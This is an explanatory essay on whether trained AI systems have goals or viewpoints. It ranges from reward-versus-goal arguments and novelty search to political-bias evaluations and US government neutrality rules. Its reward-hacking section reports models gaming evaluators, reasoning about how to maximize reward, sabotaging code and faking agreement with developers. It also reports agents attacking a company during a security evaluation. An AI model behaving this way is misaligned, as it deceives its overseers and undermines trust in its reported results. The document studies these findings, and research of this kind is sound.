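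In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained to work through problems in steps before answering. McCoy and colleagues tested it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024). On rare tasks o1 did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. On the original tests it sorted words into reverse alphabetical order about as well as into normal order, but a gap appeared when the researchers made the task harder by using only words that begin with "i". It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but its hidden reasoning used far more tokens for the second letters, the rarer task.

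These models are old now, and a current system that can run a few lines of code may never get a cipher wrong. The experiments show that a training objective can shape behaviour on tasks unrelated to it, but not that the model has a goal of predicting text. McCoy and colleagues compare the effect to human back pain, which biologists trace partly to ancestors who walked on four legs, even though people with back pain aren't trying to walk that way.

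### The case that a predictor has no goal

Early writers on AI risk mostly imagined agents that pursue goals, genies that carry out orders, or oracles that answer questions. *Simulators* (Janus, 2022) argued that these categories miss what is distinctive about models trained only to predict. *Janus' simulators* (Alexander, 2023) describes such a model as taking on whatever character the text calls for. The character may have goals, but the model drops them when the text changes. Given the record of a chess game between two beginners, a good predictor will often continue with a blunder, whereas a system with the goal of winning would play a better move.

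The way pretraining works supports this view. The model predicts text that people have already written, so its output can't affect what comes next. Pretraining therefore never strengthens a tendency to steer events so that predictions come true. A system that learns by acting is different, because its actions affect what happens to it.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would be deliberately designed to have no goals. They think current training methods can produce agents that deceive people or try to preserve themselves. The Scientist AI would help researchers understand the world, and it could also act as a guardrail for other systems. For example, before an agent carried out a plan, the Scientist AI could estimate the probability that the plan would cause harm, and a separate rule could block the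 plan if the probability was too high.

A guardrail of this kind might work without having a goal, but it would still reflect its designers' purposes, because they have to define harm and choose the threshold. A system that only answers questions can also become part of an agent. If a short program repeatedly queries a predictor for the action most likely to earn money, and then carries out that action, the combined system pursues money even though the predictor doesn't. A component's lack of a goal is therefore a useful safety property, but people can lose that safety by connecting the component to something else.

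Simulators face the same difficulty. If a model plays a hacker while it has access to a real computer, it can do the same harm whether the goal belongs to the model or to the character.

Critics can also question whether low loss implies that a model has no goal. To predict a chess grandmaster's moves, a model needs some way of working out good moves, so training for prediction can produce mechanisms for planning. A model that predicted well as a means to some private goal could have the same loss as one with no goal. This is only a possibility, but the training objective alone can't rule it out.

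### Reward is not automatically the goal

The opposite mistake is to assume that a system pursues whatever its training measured. People make it most often about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and a reward signal strengthens the ones that score well. Alex Turner attacked the assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He is mainly concerned with policy-gradient methods, which in their simplest form change the parameters $\theta$ after an action $a$ in situation $s$ by

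$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability of the action, $\eta$ is the step size and $R$ is the reward. The reward sets how much the update raises the action's probability. The network need not receive the reward as an input or represent it.

Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processing that led to the action, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize the button, because thinking about the button has never led to a reward. Turner calls a system a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward, and he doesn't expect ordinary training to produce one.

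Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce systems that want reward. He points out that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people mostly care about other things. Similarly, if a robot gets a reward only when it reaches a red object, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for getting reward, and the reward record is the same in both cases. He adds that loss signals work in a similar way.

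This argument removes some grounds for both alarm and comfort. It is a mistake to infer from the word "reward" that a system will try to seize control of its own reward signal. And if nobody can infer a model's goal from its training objective, then "it was only trained to predict" is not evidence that the model has no goal.

Turner's argument has limits, some of which he states himself. Some algorithms choose actions by calculating which ones lead to the most reward, and for those systems reward is the target. He also wrote that he had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model, which is now the standard case. A robot might learn about its button late, but a language model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and misbehaving AI before reinforcement learning begins, so it can already have thoughts about reward for that training to strengthen.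 Turner has since accepted this point and thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

### What post-training changes

In pretraining, the update for each token is almost the same as Turner's:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Pretraining uses no reward and trains the model on text that people wrote, which makes it more likely to produce such text. Reinforcement learning in post-training adds a reward and applies the update to the model's own output, so the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this move from minimizing prediction error to maximizing reward was probably important to o1's abilities.

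Training with rewards also weakens the argument that relies on the model being unable to change its training text. When a model writes code, runs it and gets a reward if the tests pass, its early steps affect the later ones, and training can favour steering towards a result. Alexander describes a model trained on human feedback as still a simulator, now fixed in the role of a helpful assistant. That may be right, but a model that always plays a character who is trying to finish the task behaves much like a system with that goal.

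The best-documented problem is reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers didn't intend, such as by writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the task. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that older systems found such tricks by trial and error, while recent models often reason about how somebody will evaluate them and act on that reasoning. OpenAI has published reasoning in which a model, dealing with a falsified survey, wrote that it must "decide what to answer to board to maximize final reward".

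That sentence is weaker evidence against Turner's theory than it seems. The model may have been using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating something it had read about AI systems. Most reward hacking is also an attempt to pass the test by illegitimate means, not to change the reward signal. Distinguishing a system that optimizes reward from one that aims to pass requires a test in which they would behave differently. An Anthropic experiment led a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, and the model did so in well under 1% of trials.

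The distinction may not matter much to somebody relying on the system. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that reward hacking has become substantially worse and more sophisticated with scale, and cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR, an organization that tests AI models, investigated the attack in August 2026 and judged that the main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Nobody at OpenAI had that purpose. It also differs from wanting a larger number in a reward register, and seems to fall somewhere between that and what the developers intended.

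Researchers disagree about how far such habits spread. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that models which learned to exploit flaws in their training tasks also began to sabotage code and fake agreement with their developers' aims. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a milder result, in which training produced a collection of tricks and "some light drive" to use them, and these generalized very little beyond chances for easy success. The two results suggest that similar rewards can produce different dispositions, so researchers have to test a model to find out its disposition and can't infer it from the reward function.

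### Searching for novelty instead of a goal

One way to challenge the idea that every learned system has a training objective is to remove the goal from the search. Lehman and Stanley (2011) did this in *Abandoning Objectives* with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly copies the highest-scoring candidate solutions in a population, with random changes. The score normally measures progress towards a goal. They argued that such a score can lead a search into a dead end, just as pulling keeps someone stuck in a Chinese finger trap when they first need to push their fingers further in.

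Their alternative, novelty search, scores each candidate by how different its behaviour is from what the search has already found. If $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the $k$ most similar behaviours in the current population and an archive of earlier discoveries, the score of candidate $x$ is

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

Candidates with high scores reproduce, and any that score above a threshold join the archive. Once several robots have fallen over in similar ways, another such fall scores very low, so the search moves on to other behaviors.

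Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, using six sensors for nearby walls and four that indicated the direction of the exit. The ordinary version of the algorithm scored a robot by how close to the exit it finished. Novelty search scored it by how far its finishing point was from those of other robots. A third version assigned scores at random.

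In an easier maze, novelty search and the ordinary version, which rewarded progress towards the exit, both succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the ordinary version about 56,000. In the harder maze, which had dead ends close to the exit, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, the ordinary version in 3 and random scoring in 4. Rewarding progress towards the exit was therefore no better than scoring at random in the harder maze.

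Novelty search still has a training objective in the usual sense, since it raises $\rho$, though the result is a striking one about goals as guides to search. Somebody also has to define the distance, a choice that Lehman and Stanley say "biases the search" and has to suit the domain. They compared finishing points because the task was to reach a place by any route. If they had compared the number of turns each robot made, a robot could have scored highly by spinning on the spot more times than any before it.

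They also tried other ways of describing a robot's behavior. Recording 200 positions along each robot's path instead of only the last one made no significant difference, and even a rough grid of sixteen squares was enough, though it took about three times as many trials. But when they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. That measure treats any two robots equally far from the exit as identical, even if they are on opposite sides of it, so the search can overlook a promising route because another robot reached a dead end at the same distance.

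Novelty search's success also depended partly on the maze. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, robots could be novel just by wandering into the empty space outside, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for objective-based search. Searching for novelty worked well in the closed maze because there were few new places to go and the exit was one of them.

The successful robots typically drove straight through the maze to the exit, even though the search that produced them rewarded being different. Novelty search cannot recognize a solution, so Lehman and Stanley still had to check each robot against their own goal to know when to stop.

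## Whether a learned system can be free of a viewpoint

A system that pursues nothing can still have a viewpoint, because it has to sort its input by some set of distinctions. The claim that a system has none comes up most often about assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose makers and buyers want to be able to call them neutral. People use that word in at least four senses:

- Freedom from assumptions means that the system relies on nothing except its data.
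- Independence means that the builders' opinions have no effect on its answers.
- Even-handedness means that it treats rival opinions equally well.
- Accuracy means that it reports settled facts correctly, whichever side they suit.

No learner can be free of assumptions, as the lamp example showed, so a serious claim of neutrality has to be about independence, even-handedness or accuracy. These can conflict. Asked "Is climate change caused by human activity?", an even-handed assistant would argue both sides with equal care, while an accurate one would answer that human activity has caused almost all of the warming since the nineteenth century, and would mention the contrary view mainly to explain why climate scientists reject it.

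"Should the government tax carbon?" is easier, because an assistant can report the evidence about emissions correctly and still give each side's best case. So somebody has to decide, for every question, whether the evidence has settled it or people disagree about priorities. People who disagree about the climate often also disagree about which kind of question they are arguing over.

Independence can also conflict with even-handedness. A model trained on unselected web text picks up the balance of opinion among people who publish online. Builders who want a more even balance have to train the model towards their own idea of what is even, which makes the model less independent of them.

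### What the United States government requires

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. It sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

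Truth-seeking requires accuracy, while the rule for developers requires independence only in intentional judgments, so a slant from the training text wouldn't break it. Vendors can also meet the rule's openness requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation.

In one of the order's examples, an image model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers, which was inaccurate. In another, a model refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but agreed to celebrate those of other races, which wasn't even-handed. These complaints are reasonable, but the order also counts the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI, and here the two principles may conflict. Obermeyer and colleagues found that hospital software gave Black patients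 the same risk scores as healthier white patients. Researchers would disagree about whether to call this systemic racism. The order doesn't make clear whether a model that used the term would be reporting research or promoting a dogma.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into instructions for agencies and repeated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". An agency has to ask vendors for their acceptable use rules, a summary of the model and its training, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. It may also ask for other information, such as the results of testing the model with pairs of prompts on political topics. The memo sets no test or passing score. A footnote suggests that truth-seeking will probably matter more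 than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents. This distinction is sensible because the kind of neutrality a system needs depends on its use.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, supports the aim of addressing biased AI in government but objects that vendors evaluate themselves, that users' complaints usually go to the vendor, and that agencies don't have to ask where the training data came from. She also writes that language models have no mechanism for determining whether something is factual. That goes too far, since developers can check answers against known facts and train a model to get more of them right. Her main example is xAI's model Grok. A coalition that includes her organization told the budget office that Grok had produced claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and cast doubt on the death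 toll of the Holocaust, yet the government kept expanding its use of the model.

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, proposed a contract clause that would have prohibited "partisan or ideological judgments", according to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026). After two rounds of public comment, it issued a version, effective October 19, that mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles". Contractors now have to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, says she doesn't know exactly what that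 phrase means. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, says the changes show how unworkable the original requirement was.

The Department of Defense kept both principles, accuracy and ideological neutrality. A company that sells the same model to a civilian agency and the Pentagon may therefore have to promise accuracy to both but neutrality only to the Pentagon, although the same executive order binds both buyers. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes guidance that gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a notice of an apparent violation.

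### From questionnaires to realistic prompts

Early tests of political bias mostly gave models a questionnaire. The Political Compass test, for example, asks how far a person agrees with 62 propositions and places the person on a chart with an economic and a social axis. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues found that most researchers who used this test had forced models to pick one of its set answers. When models could respond freely, their answers were substantially different. Their answers also changed with the method used to force a choice, with the wording of the proposition, and when they wrote open-ended text. The models are old now, but the problem is with the method. A position on the chart partly reflects the form of the question, so it is weak evidence that a model has a stable opinion.

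OpenAI similarly rejects multiple-choice tests because they cover only a small part of everyday use. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question, from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. The charged liberal question about the Mexican border mentions "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

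GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, graded the responses. It checked for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to engage without a good reason. It also scored each response overall from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The worst results for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones.

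That last result depends on how OpenAI matched the prompts. Of the border questions, the mildly liberal one is about conservatives' motives for opposing immigrants, while the mildly conservative one is about the costs of an open-border policy. If the charged prompts differ in similar ways, part of the asymmetry may come from the prompts rather than the models.

The grading also relies on OpenAI's view of what is in dispute. One-sided coverage counts as bias only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so somebody has already decided which viewpoints are legitimate. OpenAI refined the grader's instructions with the help of model answers that it wrote to illustrate its own standard of objectivity. A low score therefore means that a response is close to that standard. (Even the model answers didn't score zero.)

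OpenAI also applied the method to real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a hundred were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political responses were biased.

### Scoring even-handedness

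Anthropic published its own test a month later in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Fortune (2025) noted that the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI" at the time. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that cover 150 topics in American politics and nine types of task. Each pair consists of the same request made from opposing sides, such as a persuasive essay for a policy and one against it.

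The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, which gives the technical details, explains that it had to choose between "Response A is better", "Response B is better" and a third option, that the two are similarly helpful. If $c_i$ is the probability that the grader assigned to "similarly helpful" for pair $i$, the score for $n$ pairs is

$$\frac{100}{n}\times\big(\text{number of pairs with } c_i>0.5\big).$$

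Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic treats the top four as about equal.

The score measures how often a model favours a side, but not which side. Suppose a model writes the better essay for the left in ten pairs out of a hundred and the better essay for the right in another ten. It scores 80%, and so does a model that favours the left in all twenty. A buyer would probably want to know which model it was getting.

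The score also rewards equal quality whether or not the evidence is equal. For arguments, the grader's criteria include reputable statistics and expert testimony. If a pair asked for one essay that blames human activity for climate change and another that denies it, an honest model would have much more evidence for the first essay and could lose the point for using it. The score measures whether two responses match in quality, although Anthropic also wants Claude to be accurate and the criteria for explanations and analysis include accuracy. Setting aside any differences between versions of the model, Grok's 96% is compatible with Hickok's complaints because a model can write equally good essays for both parties and still get history wrong.

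The Claude models ran with instructions in their system prompt to follow Anthropic's ideals of even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that the system prompt can affect the results, so GPT-5's lower score may be partly due to this difference.

An obvious worry is that Claude was grading Claude. Anthropic repeated the grading with GPT-5 on a smaller sample, and the two graders agreed about even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Agreement of 92% is less impressive than it sounds when most pairs pass. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

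$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Anthropic reports a kappa of 0.55, which implies that the graders would have agreed on about 82% of pairs by chance. They disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Even close agreement wouldn't show that the graders were right, since models that learned from similar text could share a slant.

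Anthropic openly says that it trains Claude to be even-handed by rewarding answers that fit certain character traits. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal, and another is respecting traditional values "alongside more progressive viewpoints". These traits reflect Anthropic's opinions about how an assistant should discuss politics, so the training makes Claude more even-handed but less independent of those opinions. That seems a reasonable exchange, but it means that nobody can describe the result as what the data alone would have produced.

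Andrew Hall, a political economist, and two coauthors asked people, rather than a model, to judge the answers. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning, and that a small change to the prompt made many models give more neutral answers, which more users trusted. This method makes public opinion the standard, which suits the question about a carbon tax much better than the one about the causes of climate change.

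### Whether models share their makers' outlook

None of these tests measures independence directly. Maarten Buyl and colleagues came closer in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024). They asked models from several parts of the world to describe many politically important people in the six official languages of the United Nations, then examined how favourable the descriptions were. The kinds of people described favourably differed between models from different regions, and between languages for the same model. American models also differed in their support for progressive values, in ways that matched common beliefs about the companies that made them.

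The method doesn't need a neutral baseline. If one model describes a politician favorably and another doesn't, they have different viewpoints, and nobody has to decide which is right. It is harder to tell where the differences come from. Companies in one region may use similar text, hire raters with similar views and face the same laws, so a model could resemble its makers even if none of them tried to influence it. The change in viewpoint when a user switches from English to Arabic supports this, since the company stays the same. The resemblance matters to users whatever its source, but the source determines whether a company has broken a rule that forbids only intentional bias.

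### Impossible, but a matter of degree

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favoring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that nobody can fully achieve it. In their view, the ideal itself favors values such as tolerance and civility, the political center is also a position, and taking no position helps whichever side is already stronger. They argue that nobody can verify neutrality either, because an answer's consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. They add that people with their own biases produce and select the training data, and that because a model's answers vary at random, a model that is neutral on average can still give a particular user a slanted answer.

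The first of these reasons is the strongest because any standard of neutrality, however it is defined, relies on values that some people reject. Fisher and colleagues accept that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who share those values. The other reasons are weaker. The point about the middle of the spectrum is a good reply to anyone who equates neutrality with moderation, but Anthropic's test instead compares how well a model argues for each side. An assistant that declines to say how to vote probably changes very little, unlike a powerful country whose inaction can decide a conflict. Neutrality could also be hard to verify without being impossible.

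They also quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and they propose eight ways to approximate it. The table applies each to the question of whether the government should tax carbon.

| Approximation | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | It gives no help, and refusing only one side's questions is a bias |
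| Avoidance | It explains what a carbon tax is and stops there | It can frustrate users, and a bare fact may look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view | Somebody has to define "reasonable", and weak views may look as good as strong ones |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as slanted | The slant can still influence the reader |
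| Uniform neutrality | It gives every user the same answer | It ignores what a particular user needs |
| Reflective neutrality | It matches the user's own leaning | It may reinforce that leaning |
| System transparency | The company publishes the model's general leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among assistants with different leanings | Most current models lean the same way |

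These approximations can conflict. Suppose $M(x\mid u)$ is the answer that user $u$ gets to question $x$. Uniform neutrality requires $M(x\mid u)\approx M(x\mid v)$ for any two users, while reflective neutrality requires each answer to match its own user's politics. If $u$ and $v$ disagree about the carbon tax, no assistant can meet both requirements. So although neutrality comes in degrees, it can't be measured on a single scale.

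Fisher and colleagues tried their scheme on models that are now old. They first decided which kind of answer they wanted for each type of question, and they call these decisions subjective. For political opinions they wanted several viewpoints or a labelled slant, and GPT-4o gave several viewpoints 99.3% of the time. For 48 statements drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights they wanted a direct answer. GPT-4o gave one 64.6% of the time, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time. This counts against Claude only if human rights are a settled matter. Many people would agree that they are, but that is a moral judgement the researchers had to make before they could score anything. They also sketch a decision tree for choosing the right kind of answer, and admit that it has trouble with whether human activity causes climate change, because people can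 interpret the tree's steps differently.

### The illusion of objectivity in science

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett define the "illusion of objectivity" as scientists' false belief that an AI tool has no standpoint, or can represent every standpoint, when it carries the standpoints of its training data and developers. Suppose a psychologist replaces survey respondents with a language model and treats its answers as those of people in general. The model learned from writing that reached the web and passed quality filters, so its answers may represent the people who wrote it much better than they represent other people.

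Messeri and Crockett argue that there is a risk, but they do not measure how many scientists hold the false belief. The survey Johnson cites suggests that many Americans hold a similar belief, though probably few of the respondents were scientists. The same illusion also has a commercial use. Sublime argues that developers often combine the "theory-free" claim with high accuracy scores to justify calling a system fair.

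Later evidence bears more on a related warning, that AI could narrow science to the questions it is good at answering. Qianyue Hao and colleagues studied tens of millions of papers and found that scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, while AI-assisted work covered a smaller range of topics. This fits the warning but doesn't test the illusion, because a scientist can choose a topic with plenty of data while knowing that the tool has a standpoint. A direct test might give scientists identical analyses, tell half that a colleague did the work and half that a program did, and count how many in each group ask how the data was selected.

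### Whether stated assumptions are enough

People have viewpoints too, so the practical question is often whether a system does better than the person it would replace. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program on New York City bail cases to predict which defendants would miss a court date if released. In their simulations, using the predictions could have reduced missed court dates by up to about a quarter without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people jailed by about 40% without more missed dates. It could also have reduced the share of Black and Hispanic defendants among those jailed. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers relied on comparisons between strict and lenient judges. The study is still good evidence that a program full of assumptions can be both more accurate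 and fairer than people.

"Fairer" still depends on the measure, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. A judge may also care about things the program wasn't trained to predict, such as whether a defendant will lose a job, so part of the program's advantage could come from its narrower aim. If every court uses the same program, one bad assumption affects every defendant, whereas a hundred judges have different prejudices, and some will be lenient where others are harsh. The same problem arises with an assistant that has hundreds of millions of users, even if it is less slanted than a typical newspaper columnist.

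A more ambitious reply is that objectivity doesn't require freedom from assumptions. Helen Longino, whose work on values Johnson builds on, holds that objectivity belongs to a community more than to any individual in it. A community is more objective when it provides places for criticism, responds to it, and takes it from people with different outlooks. On this view, a model with stated assumptions that outsiders can test is about as objective as anything can be. Anthropic's measurement meets this standard better than OpenAI's. Anthropic released its prompts and its instructions to the grader, so a critic can replace the topics, change the threshold of 0.5 or work out which side each model favours. OpenAI published sample prompts and a simplified version of its grader's instructions, which is enough to dispute its definition of bias but not to check its numbers.

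This is the best account of objectivity for learned systems, but disclosure has limits. Builders can't disclose assumptions they haven't noticed, and squared error and word blocklists went into many systems without much thought. Disclosure also may not protect users. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that models can influence users' political decisions even when the users know about the bias. Some assumptions also can't be tested. An experiment can show whether Democrats and Republicans both find an assistant's essays fair, but not whether human rights belong on the list of settled questions. A builder has to decide whether to include them, and can at least publish the list so that people who disagree know what to object to.
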